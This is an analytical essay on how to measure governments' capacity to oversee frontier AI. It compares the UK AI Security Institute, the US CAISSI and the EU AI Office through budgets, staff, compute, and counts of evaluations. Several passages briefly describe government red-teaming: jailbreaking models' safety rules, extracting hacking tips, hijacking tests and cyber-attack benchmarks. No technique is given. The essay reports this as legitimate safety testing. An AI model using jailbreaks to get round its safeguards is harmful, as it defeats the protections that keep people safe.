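# Input and output indicators of state capacity to govern frontier AI

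## What are input and output measures of a state's capacity to govern AI?

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its official goals. Political scientists and development economists have long disagreed about how to measure it, mostly with taxes, armies and schools in mind. In the past few years, several governments have also set out to oversee frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), which raises the question of how to measure their capacity to do so.

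Most attempts to measure a state's capacity to govern AI use input or output indicators. Input indicators measure resources, such as budget, headcount and computing power. Output indicators measure work done, such as evaluations completed, rules enforced and incidents investigated. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold. A well-funded ministry may still get little done, and even a large amount of completed work may make no difference to anybody. As frontier models advance, a team that could test last year's best models may be unable to test this year's with the same computers, even though its input figures haven't changed.

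Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a dedicated AI body. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI can only test models, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share their models.

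The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was called CAISI until autumn 2026. It too can only test, since it works through voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page by its parent agency, NIST.

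The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

Because capacity is relative to official goals, these three bodies cannot be compared on a single scale. If AISI never fines anyone, that does not show a lack of capacity, because nobody has asked it to issue fines. CAISI's tasks include testing models for dangerous capabilities and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If its staff tested few models in a year but persuaded several foreign governments not to adopt new rules, it would have done well on the second task.

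### From inputs to outcomes

People who assess public programmes usually describe the work as a chain. Inputs support activities, activities produce outputs, and outputs, if all goes well, lead to outcomes, which are the changes in the world that the work was meant to achieve. A single model evaluation includes all four stages.

Suppose a developer lets AISI test a new model a few weeks before release. The inputs are the analysts' time, computing power and access to the model. The activities are the tests, in which analysts give the model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, run it many times, try to talk the model out of its refusals, and grade the results. The output is a report to the developer, which might find that a certain style of request gets past the safeguard against writing attack code. The developer then changes the safeguard. The outcome comes some months later,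 when a criminal who would have used the gap to access a hospital's records tries, fails and gives up. This outcome does not appear in any statistics.

The changed safeguard is hard to classify. One could call it an early outcome because it is a change in the world, but the developer makes it and AISI can only recommend it. It is also the last step in the chain that an observer can still connect to the test.

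Inputs also help determine how much an output is worth. Standard evaluations cap the computing power an AI agent can use on a task, and in mid-2026 the AI Security Institute showed that raising the cap changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and even how fast the frontier appears to move. So a team with ample computing power and a team short of it can test the same model and reach different conclusions, but a tally counts each report as one evaluation.

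Measures further along the chain are closer to what the public cares about, but the agency has less control over them. Nick Manning and Jordan Holt's *How can we measure state capacity?*, published by the World Bank, quotes the economist Tony Atkinson's definition of the quality of a public service as "the attributable incremental contribution of the service to the outcome". For one evaluation, this contribution is H₀ − H₁, where H₁ is the harm that happens after the evaluation and H₀ is the harm that would have happened without it. Nobody can observe H₀, though medical researchers can estimate its equivalent from similar patients who went untreated. Frontier models are so few and so different from one another that there is hardly any comparison group.

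### Records that something exists

A formal indicator records whether a law, body, plan or power exists. It measures neither resources nor work done, so it is not part of the chain, although it often appears in the same table as budgets and evaluations.

The EU provided examples of all three kinds of record within a month. In late July 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, which is an input. On 2 August the Office's enforcement powers took effect, changing the EU's entry on a yes-or-no measure of legal powers from no to yes. On 24 August the Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, which count as work done (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). During the three weeks between those dates, the EU would have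 scored high on an index of legal powers but zero on a count of formal requests.

Manning and Holt distrust formal indicators. They want "behavioral" ones, which capture how an institution functions, because governments given a checklist of best practice are tempted to copy only the legal form. Their example is the fiscal rule, a numerical limit on budget totals, which has become popular but which they judge to have a marginal effect at best on what governments do.

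Scholars still use formal indicators. Hanson and Sigman's *The State Capacity Dataset* draws on an index of "information capacity" that includes the year a country founded its statistical agency and whether it has a civil register, along with measures of its ability to hold a regular census and publish a yearbook. Using formal indicators seems reasonable for statistical agencies, because a century of existence is some evidence that a state has maintained the agency, but there is no such evidence for an enforcement power that is four months old.

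In practice people disagree about how to classify measures, and even a published report can be hard to classify. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Frontier AI Trends Report brings together two years of government-led testing, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). If AISI's job is to inform the public, the report is one large output. If its job is to get flaws fixed, the outputs were the findings it gave developers along the way, and the report is closer to publicity for them. The same two years of work would then count as dozens of outputs, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

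CAISSI presents the reverse problem. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress began asking why in August. A lack of published assessments does not show that testing has stopped, since the staff may be testing as much as before and keeping the results inside government. CAISSI has also drafted guidance for evaluating "uplift", roughly the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system, and NIST is taking public comments on it until 22 February 2027.

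A signed testing agreement is even harder to classify. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* describes the agreements that CAISSI, under its earlier name, signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The officials who negotiated them would call them outputs. A lawyer would classify them as formal, since they prove only that a document exists. An analyst waiting for a model to test would call them inputs. The analyst is probably closest, although the input is strictly the access that the agreements promise.

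Events in Britain in September 2026 show the difference between input and output measures. Developers had been voluntarily letting AISI test models before release. Then the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, and Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). AISI regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The interruption would have shown up in a list of the models AISI had in hand, but not in a list of its partner companies.

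### Why every indicator is a proxy

A state's capacity is what it could do if it had to, so an observer sees it only when the state is tested. Francis Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) illustrates this with taxation, the most common measure of state capacity. A government may collect less than it could. The United States raised far more in the two world wars than it does in peacetime, and the lower peacetime figure reflects a choice about how large the government ought to be. Two countries with identical ability may therefore tax at quite different rates.

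The number of recalls is also an ambiguous measure of a regulator's capacity. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the news agency AFP, reports that a Commission spokesman reminded AI developers in September 2026 that Brussels can "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. A year without a recall could mean that the AI Office was unable to carry one out, that no model warranted one, or that the threat was enough to make developers comply.

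Hanson and Sigman deal with this by treating capacity as a latent variable, which can't be observed directly but affects many indicators that can. In the simplest such model, each indicator *y* equals *a* + *bC* + *e*, where *C* is a country's capacity, *b* is how strongly the indicator responds to it, and *e* is everything else. With enough indicators, the errors partly cancel, so *C* can be estimated. Hanson and Sigman use 21 indicators, covering up to 177 countries from 1960 to 2015, and they acknowledge several sources of error in *e*. Figures on taxes and military spending partly reflect political preferences or whether a country was at war. Expert ratings can be biased because experts who know that an economy grew fast tend to think well of its civil servants. Hanson and Sigman combine the two types of indicator to avoid relying too heavily on either.

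Nobody can do this for AI bodies yet, because the method assumes that *b* stays the same across countries and decades, and estimating it takes thousands of yearly observations. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists AISI as the first government-backed body of its kind. AISI dates from November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in only ten other countries. Any claim that headcount is a good proxy for the capacity to govern AI therefore rests on argument or on evidence from other fields.

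### The quarrel over outputs

Much of the argument goes back to Fukuyama's paper. He defines governance as "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", whether or not the government is democratic. He separates how well officials carry out a task from whether they should have been given it, and considers four ways of measuring governance.

Fukuyama discusses four ways to measure state capacity. The first is to look at procedures, meaning whether an agency has the features Max Weber listed for a modern bureaucracy, such as a clear hierarchy, defined offices and recruitment by technical qualification. Fukuyama would keep some of this, but he notes that an impersonal, merit-based bureaucracy can still be very bad at getting things done. The second is to look at capacity in a narrower sense, meaning an agency's resources and the training and professionalism of its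 staff. He thinks central banks in the developing world are far better run than they were in the 1980s partly because their staff are better trained. The third is to look at outputs, and the fourth is to look at autonomy, meaning how much freedom politicians give an agency to decide how to do its job.

Autonomy is the least familiar of the four. An agency has more autonomy when its instructions are fewer and more general. Fukuyama describes the relation between autonomy and quality as an upside-down U, with quality highest between the two extremes. Officials with no autonomy must follow detailed rules and cannot use their judgement, while those with complete autonomy set their own goals, as the military services of Imperial Germany and Japan did when they took over foreign policy. The best level of autonomy depends on the agency's capacity, since it is safer to give discretion to competent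 professionals than to political cronies.

CAISSI shows why one might measure this separately. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, and the Associated Press found in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget and its count of evaluations could both rise while its freedom to report unwelcome results shrank. Its list of tasks raises a similar concern. It is industry's main point of contact in government, the tester of industry's products and industry's defender against foreign rules. These roles look much like the overlapping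 mandates that Fukuyama warns about.

Fukuyama keeps capacity and autonomy as measures and rejects outputs. But most of what he calls outputs (literacy, test scores, health) are outcomes in the results chain, and he slips into saying "outcome measures" himself. Only a few of his examples, such as the rate at which courts clear cases, are outputs in the narrow sense.

His main reason is that the state does not produce these results alone. The Coleman Report of the 1960s found that American children's attainment depended much more on family and friends than on what the public sector put into schools. Two states with equal regulatory capacity can also get unequal compliance because one society is better organised to resist. He adds that public services are hard to measure well. Using test scores encourages teaching to the test, and the time it takes to reach trial does not measure the quality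 of the justice. He also objects on moral grounds that a police state may cut street crime by mass arrest and torture, and would then score well on a measure based only on crime. He would rather treat results as something to be explained by the quality of government.

Mahbubani (2013), in *Mahbubani on "What is governance?"*, thought Fukuyama's measures missed the point because they concern the methods of good governance more than its results. Kishore Mahbubani, who was dean of a school of public policy in Singapore and had spent 33 years in the country's civil service, argued that excellent processes are no use if the results are bad, and that people want to know whether they are better off. He offered China's record of reducing poverty as proof of good governance, and attributed Singapore's success to capacity and a culture of service, not to autonomy.

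This is hard to dispute as a statement of what government is for, but it is a weak proposal for measurement because China's growth had many causes besides the skill of Chinese officials. That is Fukuyama's main objection, and Mahbubani does not answer it.

Fukuyama still relies on results, though. He argues that money does not guarantee performance by citing a poor and under-resourced state in north-east Brazil that achieved very good outcomes. He also argues that a World Bank index is wrong to place China only in the 60th percentile for government effectiveness, because in his estimation its national government has managed the economy well. In both cases he uses results to check a measure of capacity. This is defensible, because results may be a poor way to score one agency in one year and still be the only way to test the other measures. Statisticians call this predictive validity, meaning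 how well an indicator measured today forecasts performance in a later test.

Within a month, Fukuyama's article drew more than 15 responses from scholars on the blog of the journal *Governance*, by Manning and Holt's count. The early ones were mostly critical. According to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013), a common complaint was that he focuses too much on governments and ignores governing by private actors. The complaint is a strong one for AI, because the developers hold the models and the US government has largely left them to regulate themselves.

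Manning and Holt agree with Fukuyama about schools and hospitals, but they are willing to measure some results in central agencies, which manage money, staff and policy for the rest of government. They distinguish these agencies from delivery bodies, which provide services or regulate behaviour. Pupils' learning depends on a great many people, while keeping public spending within agreed limits depends much more on the ministry responsible. They would therefore measure what central agencies achieve by their own efforts, as well as the procedures these agencies design and enforce for everyone else. With partner organisations, they had collected about 100 such indicators, each of which had to be repeatable by a different assessor and specific enough to identify something a government could change.

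They did not design their scheme for AI, and it divides the three AI bodies between upstream and downstream. The AI Office regulates companies, which puts it downstream. AISI sits upstream in the Cabinet Office, at the centre of British government, and produces knowledge for other officials to use. An upstream measure of its work could be the number of departments that changed a plan because of an AISI finding. This would be closer to a result than a count of reports, but still within government's own control.

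### Which objections carry over to AI testing

Fukuyama's point about outside causes applies fully to the outcomes of AI governance. The number of AI-assisted break-ins a country suffers depends on criminals, on how promptly hospitals update their software, and on what developers would have fixed anyway, so a year with few break-ins is poor evidence that the country's testing body is capable.

This holds much less for evaluations, because the agency's own staff run the tests and mostly control whether the work gets done. But they depend on others for access, so two equally able teams can produce unequal work if one deals with less willing companies or a less accommodating White House. The agency also has less control over how many flaws it finds than over how many tests it runs, since the number found depends on how many flaws there were to find. The dozens of vulnerabilities AISI has found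 could reflect skilled testers or weak safeguards, and the figure should fall if developers improve their safeguards, however good the testers are.

Quality is almost as hard to measure in AI testing as in teaching, as the effect of the computing cap shows. But an AI test, unlike a child's school year, can be repeated under the same conditions. A second team can run the same tasks on the same model and compare results. This is practical wherever the second team can get the model and the first is willing to share its method, because several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework.

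The moral objection mostly doesn't apply to AISI and CAISI, which have no power to punish anyone, but it does apply to the AI Office. If the office restricted models before hearing from their providers, it would record many enforcement actions, and anyone judging its capacity would want to know how it had reached that total.

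## What do budgets, staff and computing power show about the AI bodies today?

Published budget and staff figures for the three AI bodies often disagree, even though money and staff should be easier to count than flaws found or harms prevented. Most of the disagreement arises because the sources count different people or different money.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports funding of £66 million per financial year. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury announced this as a single sum, so its effect on the annual budget depends on how many years it covers. AISI would have £106 million a year if the new money were spread over three years, or £90 million a year if it were spread over five.

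Counts of AISI's staff range from about 100 to about 250. A New York Times article from May 2026, published in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, puts the number at roughly 100. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites AISI's own figure of around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The lower number probably counts only technical staff. DSIT (2026), AISI's parent department at the time, reported over 100 technical staff in July, and the AI minister Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, spoke of "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" in October.

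The Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that this was a ceiling, with Congress allowing "up to $10 million" for fiscal 2026. Analysts at the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate about $15 million because they add half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. Both figures may be right. The American fiscal year ends on 30 September, so CAISSI would have had about $15 million for fiscal 2026 and have been back to $10 million since.

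Staff counts for the AI Office differ because they cover different parts of it. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. The 36 people Stan counted in July work in the unit that evaluates models. A few departures or a slightly different definition of the unit could explain the gap between 36 and 40. Both numbers leave out the office's compliance unit, which also enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but 140 is far too high a count of enforcement staff because much of the office does other work.

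AISI's £66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISSI's budget is therefore one-ninth of AISI's, or one-sixth counting the loan.

| Body | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million a year (AI Security Institute, undated); a further £120 million announced in October 2026 (HM Treasury) | Over 100 technical, October 2026 (Narayan); about 250 in all, August 2025 (Transformer) |
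| CAISSI | $10 million a year, November 2026 (ABC News); about $15 million in fiscal 2026 with the loan (IFP) | Enough money for about 22 people, an estimate from IFP's costs, explained below |
| AI Office | €46.5 million, a figure from autumn 2025 that may not be annual (Transformer) | Over 140, with over 40 in the safety unit, 2026, before August (Pisonero Hernández); 36 in the evaluation unit, July 2026 (Stan) |

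### Why the AI Office struggles to hire

Axel Voss, who had helped negotiate the AI Act in the European Parliament, counted about 85 people at the AI Office in December 2024, only about 30 of whom worked on the Act (Voss 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). He wanted more than 200 in the safety and compliance units alone by the end of 2025. By autumn 2025 the whole office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by December, for a total of about 160. Virkkunen's figure of "more than 140" dates from several months after that deadline.

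Pay is part of the reason. Recent job postings reviewed by Transformer offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn seven figures. AISI can't match the companies either, but it pays up to £145,000, or about $195,000, to people below its senior leadership. The Commission also takes several months to hire, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. It employs only EU citizens and informally tries to balance 27 nationalities, whereas AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

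The same amount of money therefore adds more staff at some bodies than at others. With an extra €10 million, the AI Office would probably have hired fewer evaluators than AISI, at least until the Commission changed how it hires.

### What CAISSI's tasks would cost

IFP has made the most detailed estimate of what an AI body needs. Its analysts took the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary had given CAISI, sorted them into four workstreams, and estimated the staff for each. They estimated that a "limited" centre, which would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year, and that an "equipped" one, which would do all the assigned tasks, would cost $84 million.

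IFP estimates a cost of about $350,000 per employee. This is a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest ordinary federal pay grade in Washington, multiplied by 1.8, which is roughly the ratio of NIST's internal running costs to its salaries. IFP adds support staff to the staff for the workstreams, then adds 10% of staff costs for other overheads. It then adds 10% of that larger sum for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing.

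If *P* is the total cost of staff, the budget is *P* × 1.10 × 1.18. With a budget of $84 million, *P* is about $64.7 million. The workstreams account for $52.0 million of that, which leaves $12.7 million for support staff. In the table below, IFP supplies the four workstream costs and the percentages, and the other numbers follow from them.

| Item | Cost ($ million) | Staff at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
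| Bring AI expertise into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | 13.7 | 39 |
| Share findings, shape standards, work with industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| Support staff | 12.7 | 36 |
| Other overheads (10%) | 6.5 | |
| Contracts and grants (10%) | 7.1 | |
| Computing (8%) | 5.7 | |
| Total | 84.0 | 184 |

The $84 million total is less precise than it looks. IFP says it assumed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, but $12.7 million pays for about one in four. With the stated ratios, the total would be between $74 million and $79 million. IFP also says in one place that CAISSI needs "at least" $84 million and in another that it needs "up to" that amount.

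The total depends almost entirely on two assumptions, the number of staff and the cost per employee. Everything else is calculated as a percentage of staff costs, so cutting the cost per employee by 10% would lower the total by $8.4 million. Doubling the computing line would add only $5.7 million.

The equipped version's cost per employee seems a little high, at about $456,000 including overheads, contracts and computing. AISI's £66 million, divided among 250 people, comes to about $354,000 each, although that staff count is more than a year old. IFP concedes that a flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

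The number of staff is harder to defend. IFP based it on conversations with people at leading evaluation organisations and on staffing at similar bodies, including AISI, which helps explain why the estimate is close to AISI's own budget of $89 million. The estimate is a good guide to what an American AISI would cost, but it is weak evidence that the work can't be done for less, because nobody has shown that AISI is the right size. The task list is also open to question, because the Action Plan only recommends that agencies take these actions, and a government that dropped the secondary ones would need about $26 million.

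Even so, CAISSI falls far short. At $456,000 per employee, the limited version would employ about 57 people, and $10 million pays for about 22.

For fiscal 2027 the White House asked Congress for $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. That is almost exactly the limited version, although officials wrote the request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how far AI hacking had advanced. In June a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which would permit the spending but not provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. Roll Call reported that he withdrew the proposal because he accepted that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needs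 to do its job.

Funding for CAISSI's parent department was still undecided in early December. The bill that would provide it, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was a draft awaiting committee debate on 12 November. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels as unsettled.

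### Why computing power matters

Computing is a small part of IFP's budget, but a low cap on it can make a model look weaker than it is. Evaluators measure computing in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An agent trying to break into a practice network uses tokens whenever it runs a command, reads the result or plans its next step. If it reaches the cap before it gets in, the run counts as a failure.

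AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, compares models' time horizons under different token caps. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On AISI's cyber tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

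Low token caps mislead in this way because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the tokens required grow roughly as *h*^*a*, where *h* is the time a person would take and *a* is between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those matter most for judging danger. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a cap below 30 million tokens. Newer models also use large budgets better than older ones, so a fixed cap hides some of the progress between generations. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months with the low cap. With the high cap, the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper.

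Testing a model on cyber tasks is cheap so far. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that a run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI's suite has 71 of these tasks and its testers try each one five times, so testing a model takes 355 runs and costs about $3,550. CAISSI could pay for that many times over on its present budget.

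Testing models on longer tasks would cost more. On one test in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens, 20 times AISI's cap. At AISI's highest price, such a run would cost up to $1,200. A suite of 100 tasks that long, with five attempts at each, would cost $600,000 per model, and testing a dozen models a year would cost $7.2 million. That is more than IFP's whole computing line and nearly three-quarters of CAISI's total budget. It is only a rough upper figure, since token prices may well fall. AISI also found that each doubling of the cap adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before.

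More computing power raises scores on some tests much more than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the July finding, tested six models with far more tokens than other published tests usually allow. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on research-level mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. They rose by about 1 point or less on two software engineering tests, which people already run with large token budgets, and hardly at all on medical conversations. In cybersecurity, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on a test of attacking systems, by very different amounts for different models, but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defending them. A body short of computing power is therefore most likely to misjudge how well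 models can attack systems, a task where an agent can try something, see whether it worked and try again.

More computing power also cannot fix a test that has become too easy. By May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, even with the 2.5-million cap. AISI's researchers warned that without the cap they could no longer calculate time horizons reliably, which is a reason to treat the 14 hours as approximate. These results also undermine IFP's assumption that evaluations, once built, can run "for many years" before they need major updates, so that the 70 people who build them can later move to other work. If the best models can solve nearly all of a suite within a year or two of its release, those 70 people will have to keep building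 new ones.

Computing figures also need careful reading. AISI advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing, but this is the value of national facilities it shares with others. Those facilities are most useful for models whose files anyone can download. A closed model normally runs on its developer's servers, so a tester needs paid or donated usage there.

### How large is large enough?

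A budget means little on its own, and the choice of what to divide it by can change the conclusion. IFP calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does, CAISI would get $850 million a year. That figure is hard to reproduce, because it is nearly ten times AISI's £66 million, while US federal spending is only about four times British government spending. That ratio would give roughly $350 million. In any case, budget share measures how much priority each government gives to testing, not its capacity to test, since testing a model takes the same work in a rich country as in a poor one.

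The AI industry grows too fast for its size to serve as a yardstick for agency budgets, although dividing by it has more appeal because the industry produces the models and sets the salaries of people who understand them. The Star noted in its May article that Anthropic might soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. If AISI's initial £100 million had grown at the same rate, its budget would now be over £22 billion, which nobody thinks it could use. Salaries are the part of industry spending that matters most here, because an agency has to compete with them.

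The number of frontier releases is a closer measure of the actual workload. McFadyen and colleagues list 12 models that just two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, released or shared for testing between April 2025 and April 2026. On that count, AISI has about $7.4 million per release, IFP's equipped CAISI would have $7 million, and the real CAISI has about $830,000. The true figures are lower because the list leaves out other developers such as Google. The list also counts a minor update the same as a new generation. Still, the release count is the only one of these divisors that shows when a body with a constant budget is falling behind, which happens whenever developers release models more often or each model takes more tokens to test.

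### What inputs leave out, and the case for them

These figures do not show whether a body has the power to demand anything from a developer. AISI is the best funded of the three and has no such power, while the AI Office, with a few dozen evaluators, can require access to models. Funding also does not guarantee access when developers grant it voluntarily. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, while the American agency that defends critical infrastructure was still waiting weeks later, according to IFP.

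Figures for budgets, staff and computing power also don't measure skill or leadership. AISI's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, but a team of the same size that needed six weeks would have the same headcount. AISI had an interim director in May and two directors by late November, when they signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The AI Office's safety unit had no head in the autumn of 2025, and CAISSI has no permanent leader now.

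Public budgets don't show all the resources available to AI bodies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. A table of public spending would omit the credits, which could make up two-thirds of the lab's resources and come from the companies whose products it depends on.

The argument for measuring inputs is that any task requires a minimum of staff and other resources. Narayan gave an example from British history. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills, or at least 500 mills each. However talented the inspectors were, they would rarely visit most of them. Obernolte admitted that nobody knows the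 exact minimum for AI testing, but a rough estimate is enough to show that some tasks are out of reach.

Planned spending is also published in advance, unlike outputs such as the number of flaws AISI will find in 2029. A forecaster can read the White House's request months before the fiscal year begins, and the House bill includes a sum for every year to 2032. But an authorisation may never become an appropriation, and spending can be hard to track when an institution moves. Until this year AISI's work appeared in the science department's annual report. Its move to the centre of government, which Computer Weekly reported in July, may make its spending harder to follow from one set of accounts to the next.

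These advantages are greatest when the figures are low. With a budget of $10 million, CAISI predictably will not build $24.6 million worth of evaluations next year unless Congress gives it more. We can't predict as confidently from AISI's £66 million that the tests it builds will be good.

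## What do counts of evaluations, enforcement steps and incident reports show?

A well-funded team's output should show whether it does good work. The main American figure dates from 5 May 2026, when CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced that it had completed "more than 40 such evaluations". The word "such" is broad, because the preceding sentence mentions tests before a model's release, assessments afterwards and "other research". CAISSI gave no starting date for the count. The rate is a little over two a month if the count began in November 2024, when the centre and AISI published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and between three and four if it began in June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary relaunched the centre under a new name.

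Few of these evaluations are public. NIST's list of the centre's publications up to June 2026 includes only about four reports on particular models. Two cover joint tests with AISI from 2024, and two cover models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On that count, CAISI had not published roughly nine in ten of its evaluations.

AISI publishes far more, but it doesn't keep a running total on its website. In the titles and summaries of its posts, it names about a dozen models it has tested, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The true number is higher, because some summaries don't name the models. One from March 2026 mentions only "seven large language models".

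AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report came out on 18 December 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main findings. Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. This search time is more useful than a count of jailbreaks because it measures how hard the flaws were to find.

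Some of the report's figures were soon out of date. It estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI later estimated 4.7 months. The government plans to publish the report regularly, which seems wise, but the December edition would still count as one completed report in a tally, however outdated its figures had become.

### What counts as one evaluation?

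An evaluation can be a 30-problem maths test that a model finishes in an afternoon, or several weeks of work by specialists. It can take place before or after a model's release and cover one risk or many. In July 2026, CAISI published two reports on Chinese models, six days apart, that show how much the evaluations being counted can vary. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages, while UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a single web page on a model from Moonshot AI.

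| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested it | CAISSI | AISI and CAISSI together |
| Date published | 17 July, 31 days after the model's release | 23 July, 7 days after the model's release |
| Capabilities tested | Cyber, software, science and mathematics, on nine benchmarks | Cyber only, on one benchmark and one simulated network |
| Safeguards tested | Refusal of cyber and biology requests, with and without jailbreaks | Whether the model refused during the cyber tests |
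| Resistance to hijacking | 31 public attacks, plus new ones from an automated search | Not tested |

GLM-5.2 was tested on nine benchmarks, one of which has 489 software problems. Kimi K3 was tested on only one, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. Each task requires the model to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and reproduced two of the developer's published results to check its setup. The testers said the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

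The smaller report supports weaker conclusions. In its tests, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in one of ten attempts, while the best American models had finished it in six or seven out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, based on a 95% confidence interval. The test therefore shows that Kimi K3 can complete such an attack, but not how often it would.

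The smaller report, on Kimi K3, may still have been the more useful one. It came out four days before 27 July, the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. The GLM-5.2 report came out a month after anyone could download that model. An official deciding how to respond to a new model may well prefer an early, rough assessment to a thorough one that arrives a month later, so weighting evaluations by size would not make the count a reliable indicator.

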